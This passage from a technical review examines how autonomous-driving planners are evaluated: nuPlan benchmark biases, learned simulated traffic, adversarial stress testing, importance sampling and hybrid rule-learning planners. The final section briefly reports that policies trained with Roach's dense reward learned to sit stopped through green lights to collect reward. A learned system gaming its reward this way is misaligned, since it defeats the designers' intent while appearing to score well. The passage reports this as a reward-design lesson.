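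One reason is that an open-loop score measures how far a planner's path is from the human driver's, regardless of danger. Suppose the human driver passes a cyclist at a steady 10 m/s, leaving a gap of 1.5 metres. One planner copies this speed but steers 1.5 metres closer and hits the cyclist, though it is never more than 1.5 metres from the human path. Another planner stays behind the cyclist at 5 m/s and harms nobody, but after eight seconds it is 40 metres behind the human driver, so it gets a worse open-loop score than the planner that crashed.

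The open-loop score also depends heavily on planned points that the car never reaches. Dauner and colleagues built a hybrid planner whose network shifts only the distant points of PDM-Closed's path. It scores 84 in open loop, double PDM-Closed's score, but drives no better because nuPlan's controller uses only the start of each plan. Dauner and colleagues concluded that predicting a human path and driving well are separate tasks.

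Learned planners now score much higher in closed loop than they did in 2023, so the size of the gap measured then is out of date. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scores 90 in log replay and 83 in IDM traffic. It attributes the drop to imitation planners seeing only recorded traffic during training. The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, learned by trial and error in nuPlan and scores 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

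### Learned traffic in nuPlan-R

IDM vehicles never change lanes, steer around an obstacle or let another vehicle in from the side, so a planner might score well by exploiting their simplicity. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. At each step, the model generates new movements for the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. All other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

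The researchers ran the same planners with both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenarios and on Test14-hard.

| Planner | Random, IDM | Random, nuPlan-R | Hard, IDM | Hard, nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
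| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed fell from well ahead of Diffusion Planner and PlanTF to behind both, but it kept a small lead on the random set. Four of the five learned planners scored higher than before, while RasterModel scored slightly lower on both sets. Peng and colleagues conclude that simple traffic had made rule-based planners look better than they were, and that nuPlan-R shows more clearly how well learned planners interact.

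PlanTF's six-point lead over PDM-Closed on the hard set came from the quality of its runs. It scored above half on every main measure in 67.3% of scenarios, compared with 46.7% for PDM-Closed. The two planners avoided disastrous runs, those scoring zero, about equally often (79.4% of scenarios for PlanTF and 80.9% for PDM-Closed).

### The same question with SMART traffic

A month earlier, Hagedorn and colleagues had also put learned traffic into nuPlan, with a different result. They used SMART, a motion-token model with 1,024 standard movements of half a second each, and trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios.

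Nearly every planner scored lower with SMART traffic, including the learned planners that had gained in nuPlan-R. The next table compares the Test14-hard results with log-replay scores. The log-replay scores for the two planners are published values that Look lists, and the human path's score comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Where two studies ran IDM traffic, the table gives both values.

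| Who drives | Log replay | nuPlan-R | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 86.0 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 67.3 | 75 / 76 | 74 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 75.7 | 69 / 68 | 63 |

The nuPlan-R scores are almost the same as the log-replay scores. This suggests that nuPlan-R's traffic stays close to the recordings, probably because most of its vehicles replay them. The learned vehicles also receive a goal, and if that goal comes from the recording, they will tend to head where the real vehicle went. The human path scores 17 points higher in nuPlan-R than in IDM traffic, which fits this explanation, because a replayed path cannot react and so does best when the other vehicles move as they did in the recording.

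So the learned planners' rise in nuPlan-R may mostly be due to traffic following the log again, and is weak evidence that they negotiate better with other drivers. Similar averages could still come from different behaviour in individual scenes, and Peng and colleagues did not report log-replay scores for their planners. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a later planning study, tests in log replay, IDM traffic and SMART traffic, which makes this kind of comparison possible.

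### What the falls under SMART mean

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners lose most in simple scenarios and rule-based planners lose most in hard ones. On Val14, the imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and the rule-based planners lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, the imitation planners lost 2.8 and the rule-based planners lost 4.5.

But the rule-based average covers only two planners, and their losses changed in opposite directions from Val14 to Test14-hard. The plain IDM planner lost nothing on Val14 and seven points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed, the best rule-based planner, does not follow the pattern, since it lost four points on Val14 and only two on Test14-hard.

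A lower score does not always mean worse driving either. On Val14, PDM-Closed lost 2.8 points on progress when SMART replaced IDM, but only 0.3 on collisions. In scenarios where it followed another vehicle, its overall score fell by 14 points. nuPlan measures progress relative to the human driver's, so if the simulated car ahead drives more slowly than the real one did, the planner loses points for staying safely behind it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that measures tied to the human recording penalise planners that do not imitate the human driver, even in IDM traffic, and that this partly explains the shifts in both studies.

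In some scenarios, planners did better with SMART traffic. The IDM planner gained 9 points in lane changes and 12 when driving past pick-up and drop-off areas. SMART vehicles take neighbouring lanes into account, while IDM vehicles, like the IDM planner, do not. The IDM traffic therefore partly caused some of the poor results in interactive scenes.

Hagedorn and colleagues also used interPlan's lane-change scenarios to stress-test planners. In the densest traffic, switching the simulated traffic from IDM to SMART lowered PDM-Closed's score from 62 to 46 and CaRL's from 66 to 29, and three older learned planners fell to zero. The researchers conclude that learned planners fail abruptly while rule-based ones fail gradually. The evidence is thin, because there are only ten scenarios at each density and Diffusion Planner's score rose from 16 to 27. PDM-Closed also keeps many of its points by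 not attempting the lane change.

CaRL's fall is still a useful warning, because CaRL had trained among IDM vehicles and a test with the same vehicles could not show how much it relied on their behavior.

### Choosing the hard scenarios

Cheng and colleagues introduced Test14-hard in the same study as PlanTF, and the way they chose its scenarios puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type in which it scored lowest.

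Suppose two planners each fail in 10 of 100 scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. If researchers keep the 20 scenarios in which the first planner did worst, those will include all 10 of its failures but only about two of the second planner's. The first planner then succeeds in 50% of the chosen scenarios and the second in about 90%, although the two are equally good.

PDM-Closed's scores show signs of this. On Val14, it scores about the same in log replay (92.8) and IDM traffic (92.1), but on Test14-hard it scores ten points lower in log replay than in IDM traffic. This gap would be expected if the selection runs used log replay, because changing the traffic changes the scenes and undoes part of the selection. It would also explain why PDM-Closed fell in nuPlan-R, whose traffic seems to resemble log replay.

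Look's results show that Test14-hard is not hard for every hand-written planner. One of the textbook planners, a lattice that follows the mapped route, scored 75.3 in log replay, close to Diffusion Planner's 76.0. In IDM traffic it scored 79.3, ahead of PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner. PDM-Closed's weakness on this set is therefore poor evidence about rule-based planners in general.

### Shared scoring and shared training data

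Benchmark design can also help PDM-Closed, because the planner's own scoring resembles nuPlan's. Look's lattice uses its own costs instead, and it scored 90.4 on Val14 with IDM traffic, within two points of PDM-Closed. The resemblance therefore seems to matter less than one might fear. But Look tuned the lattice's settings against the official score on 84 nuPlan training scenarios, so the lattice also had some indirect help from nuPlan's scoring.

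Learned traffic could favour learned planners in a similar way. SMART and the imitation planners all learned from nuPlan's recordings, so SMART's vehicles may behave like the traffic in the planners' training data. But the imitation planners lost points on average on both sets when SMART replaced IDM, so any such advantage was probably not large, though the shared data may have reduced their losses.

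### Eight kinds of traffic

A wider comparison, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of scenes can matter more than the choice of traffic. It used two sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, one chosen at random and one made up of scenarios with many interactions. It tested each planner against eight kinds of traffic, three of which are in the table.

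| Planner | Interactive: log replay | Interactive: IDM | Interactive: SMART | Random: log replay | Random: IDM | Random: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 20.6 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 56.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Policy trained by trial and error | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 56.5 |
| SMART used as a planner (imitation) | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |

With all eight kinds of traffic, PDM-Closed did better than the policy trained by trial and error when tested on the random set of scenes, and worse when tested on the interactive set.

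The interactive set was bound to be difficult for PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes. The selection formula gave double weight to scenarios in which reaching the goal required a lane change or a turn, and a planner that misses the goal scores zero. The simulator also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, where written rules should be useful.

The imitation planner had its best results in log replay on both sets, better even than in traffic made up of copies of itself. The other two planners did worse in log replay than in IDM or SMART traffic. This supports the suspicion that log replay favours imitation.

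### How researchers measure realism

The argument for replacing IDM depends on learned traffic being more like real traffic. The simplest measure of this is the average distance between where a simulated vehicle goes and where the real one went. Over eight seconds, Hagedorn and colleagues report 0.75 metres for SMART and 9.6 for IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues found a smaller gap on their interactive set, with 3.7 metres for a smaller version of SMART and 7.4 for IDM. This measure penalises a simulated driver who turns left where the real one went straight on, even if both choices are normal.

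Other measures compare how often events occur in simulated and real traffic. Peng and colleagues compared the distributions of time to collision between vehicles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. If 20% of real encounters and 5% of simulated ones came within three seconds of a collision, and all other encounters were grouped together, the divergence would be about 0.03. Peng and colleagues measured 0.062 for IDM, which keeps unusually large margins, and 0.015 for nuPlan-R's vehicles.

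Simulated vehicles can count as unrealistic because they drive perfectly. In the same tests, IDM vehicles never left the road, while recorded vehicles did so 4.4% of the time according to the map, and nuPlan-R's vehicles did so 4.8% of the time.

The realism meta-metric, from a Waymo competition for traffic models, combines measures of motion, interaction and keeping to the road. On Distelzweig and colleagues' scenarios, real traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM 0.67 and random movement 0.41. IDM's score is two-thirds of the way from random movement to real traffic, and SMART's is about 85%.

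These figures describe ordinary traffic much better than volatile traffic. If one driver in 10,000 swerves, a simulator that leaves out every swerve will match the real distributions almost perfectly. Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART choose the most probable movement each time to make results repeatable, so its vehicles never make a less probable one. The recordings also show only how people react to a human driver. When a planner stops where a person would have gone, there is no record of what the driver behind would have done.

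## Tests built to find failures

The most direct way to test an automated car is to let it drive in real traffic and count what goes wrong. Because serious failures are rare, this takes a very long time, so researchers also build tests to provoke them.

### How far a car must drive without a death

If deaths occur at a steady rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its rate is no higher than 3/n, with 95% confidence.

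The American traffic death rate for 2025 was 1.1 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Showing that a learned driving policy has a rate no higher than that takes 3/0.000000011, or about 273 million, miles without a death. An early estimate for the first half of 2026, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), is lower, at 1.02, so matching it would take a longer test of about 294 million miles.

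The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night about 12.5 years.

Fleets have grown since then. At Waymo's late-2025 pace of two million miles a week, driving 273 million miles takes just over two and a half years, and the company's published comparison with human drivers already covers 271.3 million. But the 3/n bound assumes that nobody dies and that the cars don't change. One death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. Waymo also updates its software, and one release led to the school-bus violations, so miles driven before an update are weaker evidence of how the cars will drive after it.

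Measuring a death rate takes many more miles than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n bound requires only about 4 million injury-free miles.

Testing selected scenarios avoids long uneventful stretches of driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) measures safety as the probability of failure per scenario. By the same bound, 3,000 scenarios without a failure would put that probability below 1 in 1,000, as long as the scenarios are a random sample of those the car will meet. Scenarios chosen for their difficulty are not a random sample, so the bound does not apply to them.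 In the paper's models, neither scenario tests nor road miles are always the better method.

### Searching for a collision

In an adversarial search, software varies what another actor does until the policy under test fails. For example, the ego vehicle may be travelling at 15 m/s when a car from the next lane, at the same speed, moves in front of it and brakes to a stop. The search repeats four steps:

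1. The software chooses a move for the other car, such as cutting in 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.
2. It runs the policy in simulation against that move.
3. It scores how close the run came to failure, for instance by the smallest gap between the cars.
4. It adjusts the move to make the score worse, within limits that keep the other car's behaviour plausible.

Suppose both cars brake equally hard, but the ego vehicle starts half a second later and loses 7.5 metres of the gap in that time. A cut-in at 30 metres then leaves 22.5 metres, one at 20 leaves 12.5, one at 10 leaves 2.5, and one at 7 causes a collision. If the software recorded only whether the cars collided, the first three runs would look the same, and the results wouldn't show which way to adjust the distance to find a failure. The search doesn't need to inspect the policy's code or network, so it works on both rule-based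 and learned planners.

The link between an actor's movements and the outcome is often less orderly. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. In 2% of 1,294 randomly chosen combinations, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. These failures followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

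Choosing tests at random is practical when three numbers define each test. It becomes very inefficient when several actors can each change speed and direction many times, so most methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next test.

### The most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

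maximise P(s0, a0, …, st, at), subject to st being in E

Here each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a move by the surroundings, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. Suppose a policy crashes when one driver makes a swerve with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also crashes when three drivers independently make moves with a probability of 1 in 100 each, or 1 in a million together. Adaptive stress testing would report the single swerve, because it is 100 times as likely.

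The search is also a trial-and-error learning problem, in which the software learns to control the car's surroundings and the driving policy is part of the environment it acts on. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and devotes more runs to the promising ones.

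Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes that no policy could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. The first happens because the formula has no term for whether the policy could have done better, and the second because small variations on a probable crash also score well. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search's reward and found a wider range of failures.

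### Equal failure rates, different collisions

Newer methods start from a learned model of traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) uses a diffusion model trained on recorded drives to generate ordinary traffic, then steers a few vehicles towards a collision. To choose these vehicles, the software finds those that come closest to colliding with others in a normal simulation. A language model then rules out any that could not plausibly interfere, such as parked cars. A penalty grows as the steered traffic departs from what the diffusion model would normally produce. The software can also make a distant car disturb a nearer one, which then gets in the ego vehicle's way.

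Guo and colleagues attacked three driving policies: one that follows lanes by hand-written rules; the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which they class as physics-based; and BITS, a hybrid with learned parts. Each collision column gives the share of all runs that had that kind of collision.

| Policy | Failure rate | Front | Side | Rear | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following rules | 51.43% | 11.43% | 42.86% | 28.57% | 2.11 m/s |
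| IDM | 51.43% | 25.71% | 24.71% | 25.71% | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS (hybrid) | 25.71% | 17.14% | 20.00% | 17.14% | 19.70 m/s |

The lane-following policy and IDM failed equally often, but the lane-following policy had far more side collisions. Guo and colleagues suggest that it holds its lane too rigidly when another car cuts in, while IDM fails against many different manoeuvres. These two faults would need different repairs, and the overall failure rate doesn't show which one a policy has.

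The evidence for these diagnoses is weaker than the table suggests. The shares for front, side and rear collisions add up to more than the failure rate, so some runs must count under more than one type. All but one of the percentages are multiples of 1/35, so there may have been as few as 35 runs per policy. If so, the lane-following policy had 15 runs with side collisions and IDM had about 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

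BITS failed half as often as the other two policies, but it crashed at about nine times their impact speed. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a typical BITS crash would involve roughly 80 times as much energy and be far more dangerous. BITS would still rank as the safest of the three by failure rate alone.

The failure rates also depend on the attack method. On nuScenes recordings, different methods produced rates from 1.2% to 60.3%. A 51% failure rate under attack therefore does not measure how often a policy would crash on the road.

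Guo and colleagues then used the attacks to retune the lane-following policy. In the scenes used for tuning, failures disappeared under a mild attack and fell by 43% under a stronger one. In other scenes they fell by 30% to 37.5%. Testing the retuned policy against a different attack method would show whether it also fails less often there.

### From test failures to a rate on the road

Importance sampling can turn results from deliberately dangerous traffic into an estimate for ordinary traffic. The tester makes a rare event common, then gives each result a weight that reverses the change:

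weight = natural probability / probability in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in naturally occurs with probability 0.00001 per run, and the tester raises this to 0.1. The policy fails in 200 of 10,000 runs, all of them with the cut-in. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, so the estimated natural failure rate is 200 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 2 per million runs.

The cut-ins alone give the same failure rate. About 1,000 of the runs contained a cut-in, and the policy failed in 20% of those. Multiplying 20% by the natural probability of a cut-in, 1 in 100,000, again gives 2 in a million. Seeing 200 failures in ordinary traffic would take about 100 million runs.

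The roughly 9,000 runs without a cut-in produced no failures, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n bound, the policy's failure rate in such runs could be as high as 1 in 3,000, more than 160 times the estimate of 2 in a million. That estimate is precise only for failures involving a cut-in, the kind the tester made common.

### Dense reinforcement learning

With many vehicles on the road, it is hard to choose by hand which moves to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Most simulated vehicles behave as they would in ordinary traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move with a probability the network learned.

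Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled to learn how to provoke failures because dangerous moments are rare in driving data (the "curse of rarity"). Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful moments and joins the rest together before training. In a simpler task, where a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward only for causing a crash, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps but not from the full data.

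Feng and colleagues tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in the hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rate from hostile traffic matched the rate from ordinary traffic within the precision of the test. Reaching that precision took an average of 91,000 runs in hostile traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times as many.

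The reduction in runs is smaller than the rise in crashes because the crashes' weights vary. If a few crashes carry most of the weight, the estimate depends heavily on how many of them happen to occur, so it takes more runs to become stable.

### When the natural probability is wrong

In the cut-in example, suppose the true natural probability is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 20 in a million, ten times the estimate. With 200 failures, the estimate has a margin of error from chance of about 14%. More simulation would narrow that margin but would not correct the tenfold error.

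The natural probability usually comes from recordings, which contain few dangerous events. Four cut-ins in 400,000 recorded stretches of road would give the assumed probability of 1 in 100,000. But a count of four is consistent with a true average of about 1 to 10, so the policy's failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 in a million.

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because, on average, it gives the same result as testing in their model of ordinary traffic. They argue that this model represents real traffic because they built it entirely from driving data. Their argument is reasonable for common manoeuvres, but the crash rate depends on rare ones, for which the recordings provide the least evidence.

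A wrong estimate of an event's probability matters less when comparing two planners that fail in the same event. If a second planner fails in 100 of the 10,000 runs, all with the cut-in, it is half as likely as the first to fail in a cut-in, however common cut-ins are in real traffic. But if its failures involve pedestrians stepping into the road instead, which planner is safer depends on how common both events are.

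### Whether anyone could have avoided the crash

In the earlier search, the other car could cut in closer and closer until a crash was certain. At 15 m/s with a 2-metre gap, a driver would have to react within 0.13 seconds to avoid hitting a car that brakes as hard as their own can. No human could do that, so the crash is weak evidence of how well the policy handles a cut-in.

One way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to put another driver in the same situation, such as a reference-driver model or a second planner, like those that Look and Gerstenecker and colleagues used. If the second driver gets through, the crash was avoidable, but if it also crashes, there may still have been a way through that neither driver found.

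A planner with privileged input can make this check too generous. For example, it might brake for a child hidden behind a van from the tested car's sensors. A fair comparison would limit the planner to what those sensors could detect.

The check's starting point also matters, as it did for the Santa Monica collision. Discarding every crash that was unavoidable in its last second would exclude crashes that a policy caused by driving too fast past parked cars.

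### Whether anyone would drive like that

Limits on the attacker strongly affect how many failures a search finds. Guo and colleagues' method includes a part that keeps vehicles on the road and within physical limits. With those limits in place, the failure rate was 3.6% without an attack and 51% with one. Removing them raised the failure rate under attack to 88%, but also raised the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road from 0.1% to 1.4% and the average impact speed from about 2 to 17 m/s.

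Their realism score compares statistics of how simulated and real vehicles move, so a single swerve barely changes it, as with the realism measures for learned traffic. Ordinary movements can also combine into an implausible scene, such as one driver braking just as another blocks the only escape route. Adaptive stress testing penalises such coincidences for their low combined probability, but only if its traffic model estimates that probability correctly.

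Implausible attacks can still help engineers find faults. A crash caused by a driver who deliberately steers at the ego vehicle may reveal that the planner never considers leaving its lane. But the crash should count towards the ego vehicle's estimated crash rate only if the tester can say how often people drive like that.

### Whether the failure happens outside the simulator

Fremont and colleagues took seven of their simulated pedestrian cases to a test track in California. They used a real car running the open-source driving system Apollo, and a dummy that a motor pulled across the road. They had built a detailed simulated copy of the track, so the street was the same in both tests.

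| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but near failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and 93.3% of those based on simulated passes were safe, so simulated failures predicted unsafe runs much better than chance. One of the five unsafe runs based on simulated failures ended with the car hitting the dummy. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 90% for the first group and from 70% to nearly 100% for the second, even if every run is treated as independent.

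Individual track runs often differed a lot from their simulations. In one case, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, the minimum distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

The researchers then simulated four of the track runs again using the timing they had measured. The car's real and simulated paths differed by about 1 metre on average, while repeated simulations of the same case differed by 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

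Track recordings also helped locate the faults. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. The collision was a perception failure, because Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

This small study used one scenario and driving software from 2019, so its percentages may not apply to current systems. Feng and colleagues later drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. This tested the car's computer, steering and brakes together, but its cameras and lidar could not detect the simulated vehicles.

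For a safety claim, the simulated passes matter more than the simulated failures because there are so many more of them. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, 98% of cases were safe. If 1% of those would be unsafe on the track, they would add nearly as many real failures as the 2% that the simulator flagged. By the 3/n bound, showing that the share is below 1% would take 300 track runs of randomly chosen passes, with no failures. The team managed about 25 runs in half a day, so testing this one scenario would take about twelve half-days.

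## Combining rules with learning, and training without human demonstrations

When a test shows that a learned planner drives into vehicles it has detected, engineers can add hand-written rules around the network or train it differently. For example, they can train it by trial and error in simulation instead of on recordings of human driving.

### Rules that choose among learned paths

In one kind of hybrid planner, the network proposes several paths, and hand-written, rule-based code simulates and scores them, much as PDM-Closed does with its own proposals. The car follows the path with the best score. On the street with the delivery van, the network might propose waiting behind the cyclist, passing with a wide gap and passing with a narrow one.

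According to *CaRL*, PLUTO's network outputs several paths and scores each one, and engineers can combine these scores with PDM-Closed's.

This arrangement corrects bad rankings. The rules can pick a rare emergency manoeuvre that an imitation network ranks near the bottom, but only if the network proposed it. The rules also depend on their own forecast. If the cyclist swings out further than forecast, the narrow pass may get the best score and still end in a collision.

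### Rules that adjust a learned path

Refinement starts from a single learned path. In the version that *RAD-LAD* describes, the software adds slightly shifted copies of that path and the rule-based planner's proposals, scores all the paths and follows the highest-scoring one. If the network's path passes 0.8 metres from a cyclist and a shifted copy passes 1.3 metres away, the copy will normally score higher under the rules.

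This removes small approximation errors and also limits drift, because the check repeats every planning cycle. A small shift cannot correct a path that goes the wrong way round the van, though one of the rule-based proposals might. Errors in the forecast remain here too.

The next table shows nuPlan scores in reactive traffic. The figures come from Look, *CaRL* and *RAD-LAD*.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard |
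|---|---|---|
| PLUTO, network only | 80.0 | 59.7 |
| PLUTO with rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, network only | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| RAD (rules only) | 92.3 | 80.5 |

With reactive traffic, refinement raised Diffusion Planner's score by 10.1 points on Val14 and 12.8 on Test14-hard. In log replay, the gains were only 4.4 and 2.9 points. Much of the larger gain probably comes from correcting the distribution shift that imitation planners face when traffic reacts.

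On Val14, the refined Diffusion Planner scores only 0.8 points higher than PDM-Closed, which has no network. Adding rules to the network thus helped far more than adding the network to rules. On Test14-hard, the lead over PDM-Closed is 6.8 points, but that set consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly, and RAD comes within 1.5 points of the refined planner. The rules also score paths much as nuPlan does, so some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark.

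Rule-based scoring helped less on interPlan, a set of deliberately unusual scenes. Wu and colleagues list the learned planner FlowDrive at 37.0 without PDM-Closed's scorer and 44.1 when that scorer ranked its paths. PDM-Closed itself scores 42. The scorer may help less here because it penalises moves these scenes require, such as using the oncoming lane to pass a wreck.

All these planners received true positions from the simulator. The best evidence on learned perception comes from tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues. UniAD's hand-written optimiser prevented more than half of the crashes with stationary vehicles in those tests, but a crash still occurred in one run in three.

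### Rules that take over in an emergency

An emergency override lets the network drive until a separate check predicts a collision, then brakes. PDM-Closed applies such a check to its own paths, looking two seconds ahead. The same approach works on a learned planner's output, and Look names SafetyNet and InterFuser as systems that use hand-written rules to check or constrain that output.

An override prevents the crudest errors, such as a path straight through a parked van. It cannot respond to an object that perception missed, and it may act too late. Suppose it reacts to a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead and brakes at 7 m/s². At 10 m/s, a town speed, the obstacle is 20 metres away and the car needs about 7 metres to stop. At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, the obstacle is 60 metres away and the car needs 64, so it cannot stop in time.

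Braking may also be the wrong response. In the tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, avoiding the oncoming vehicles required steering, so an override that can only brake would not have avoided them.

### A network that corrects a rule-based path

In PDM-Hybrid, the hybrid planner by Dauner and colleagues, the rules of PDM-Closed plan the path and a network adjusts it. The network shifts only the points more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. It can therefore make the plan look more human, but it can't cause a collision or improve the driving. In tests by Peng and colleagues, PDM-Hybrid always scored within a point of PDM-Closed. It keeps all of PDM-Closed's errors, including its inability to change lanes. The network's correction would matter only if some other part of the car used the distant points.

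### What language adds in RAD-LAD

*RAD-LAD*, from March 2026, combines RAD with LAD, a learned planner built on a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. LAD takes in a single sequence that contains a written prompt and numbers representing the map and the positions of actors, then picks a path from a fixed library. It can generate a short explanation before picking. For speed, the explanation follows a template with two blanks, one for the type of situation and one for what the car is doing, such as turning left.

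LAD takes 43 milliseconds to produce a plan without text and 102 milliseconds with up to ten units of text. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 0.9 metres in the extra time, so the text does not rule out real-time use.

The published breakdown on Test14-hard starts from PlanTF, the imitation planner from which LAD takes its scene encoder:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.6 |
| With up to 128 moving objects as input instead of 32 | 59.7 |
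| With static objects added | 68.5 |
| With a path chosen from the library | 68.9 |
| With the language model and general questions about driving | 69.8 |
| With descriptions of the car's own manoeuvre | 70.8 |

The last two steps together add 1.9 points, compared with 8.8 from giving the planner information about cones and barriers. The 1.9 points may not all come from language, because one of those steps also introduces a much larger network. On the ordinary scenarios of Val14, LAD scores 78.4, below Diffusion Planner's 82.8.

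On interPlan, LAD scores 40, RAD 72 and the combination 74. *RAD-LAD* suggests that the improvement over RAD shows language helps most in scenes that require understanding other road users. However, interPlan has 80 scenarios, each counting for up to 1.25 points, so two scenarios could account for the whole 2-point gain.

RAD's own score is more important. On a separate set of interPlan scenarios, adding a reward for getting closer to the destination raised the score from 84.3 to 90.2, and letting RAD bend road rules when the way is blocked raised it to 93.0. However, RAD is not purely hand-written, because the candidate paths it chooses from include a library that software extracted from human drives by clustering.

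### CaRL and the choice of reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a number. In *CaRL*, the reward at each step is

reward = route completed in this step × product of penalty factors − T

The whole route is worth 100 points. Each penalty factor is between 0 and 1, and drops below 1 when the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A step that completes 0.2% of the route earns 0.2 points, or 0.1 if the car is speeding and the factor for speeding is 0.5. A collision ends the drive, so the car earns no more points. T also subtracts one point for a collision or for running a red light.

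The simplicity is deliberate. An earlier planner, Roach, earned reward at every moment for matching an ideal speed, position and direction set by hand-written rules. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earned the full speed reward. Some policies trained with this reward learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one.

The simple reward also made better use of computing power. When the number of examples averaged in each training update increased from 256 to 1,024, the driving score in CARLA rose from 21 to 38 with the simple reward but fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's. After 300 million training steps, CaRL scored 64, two points above an imitation planner and nine below the rule-based PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage because it receives the type of each upcoming scenario from the simulator.

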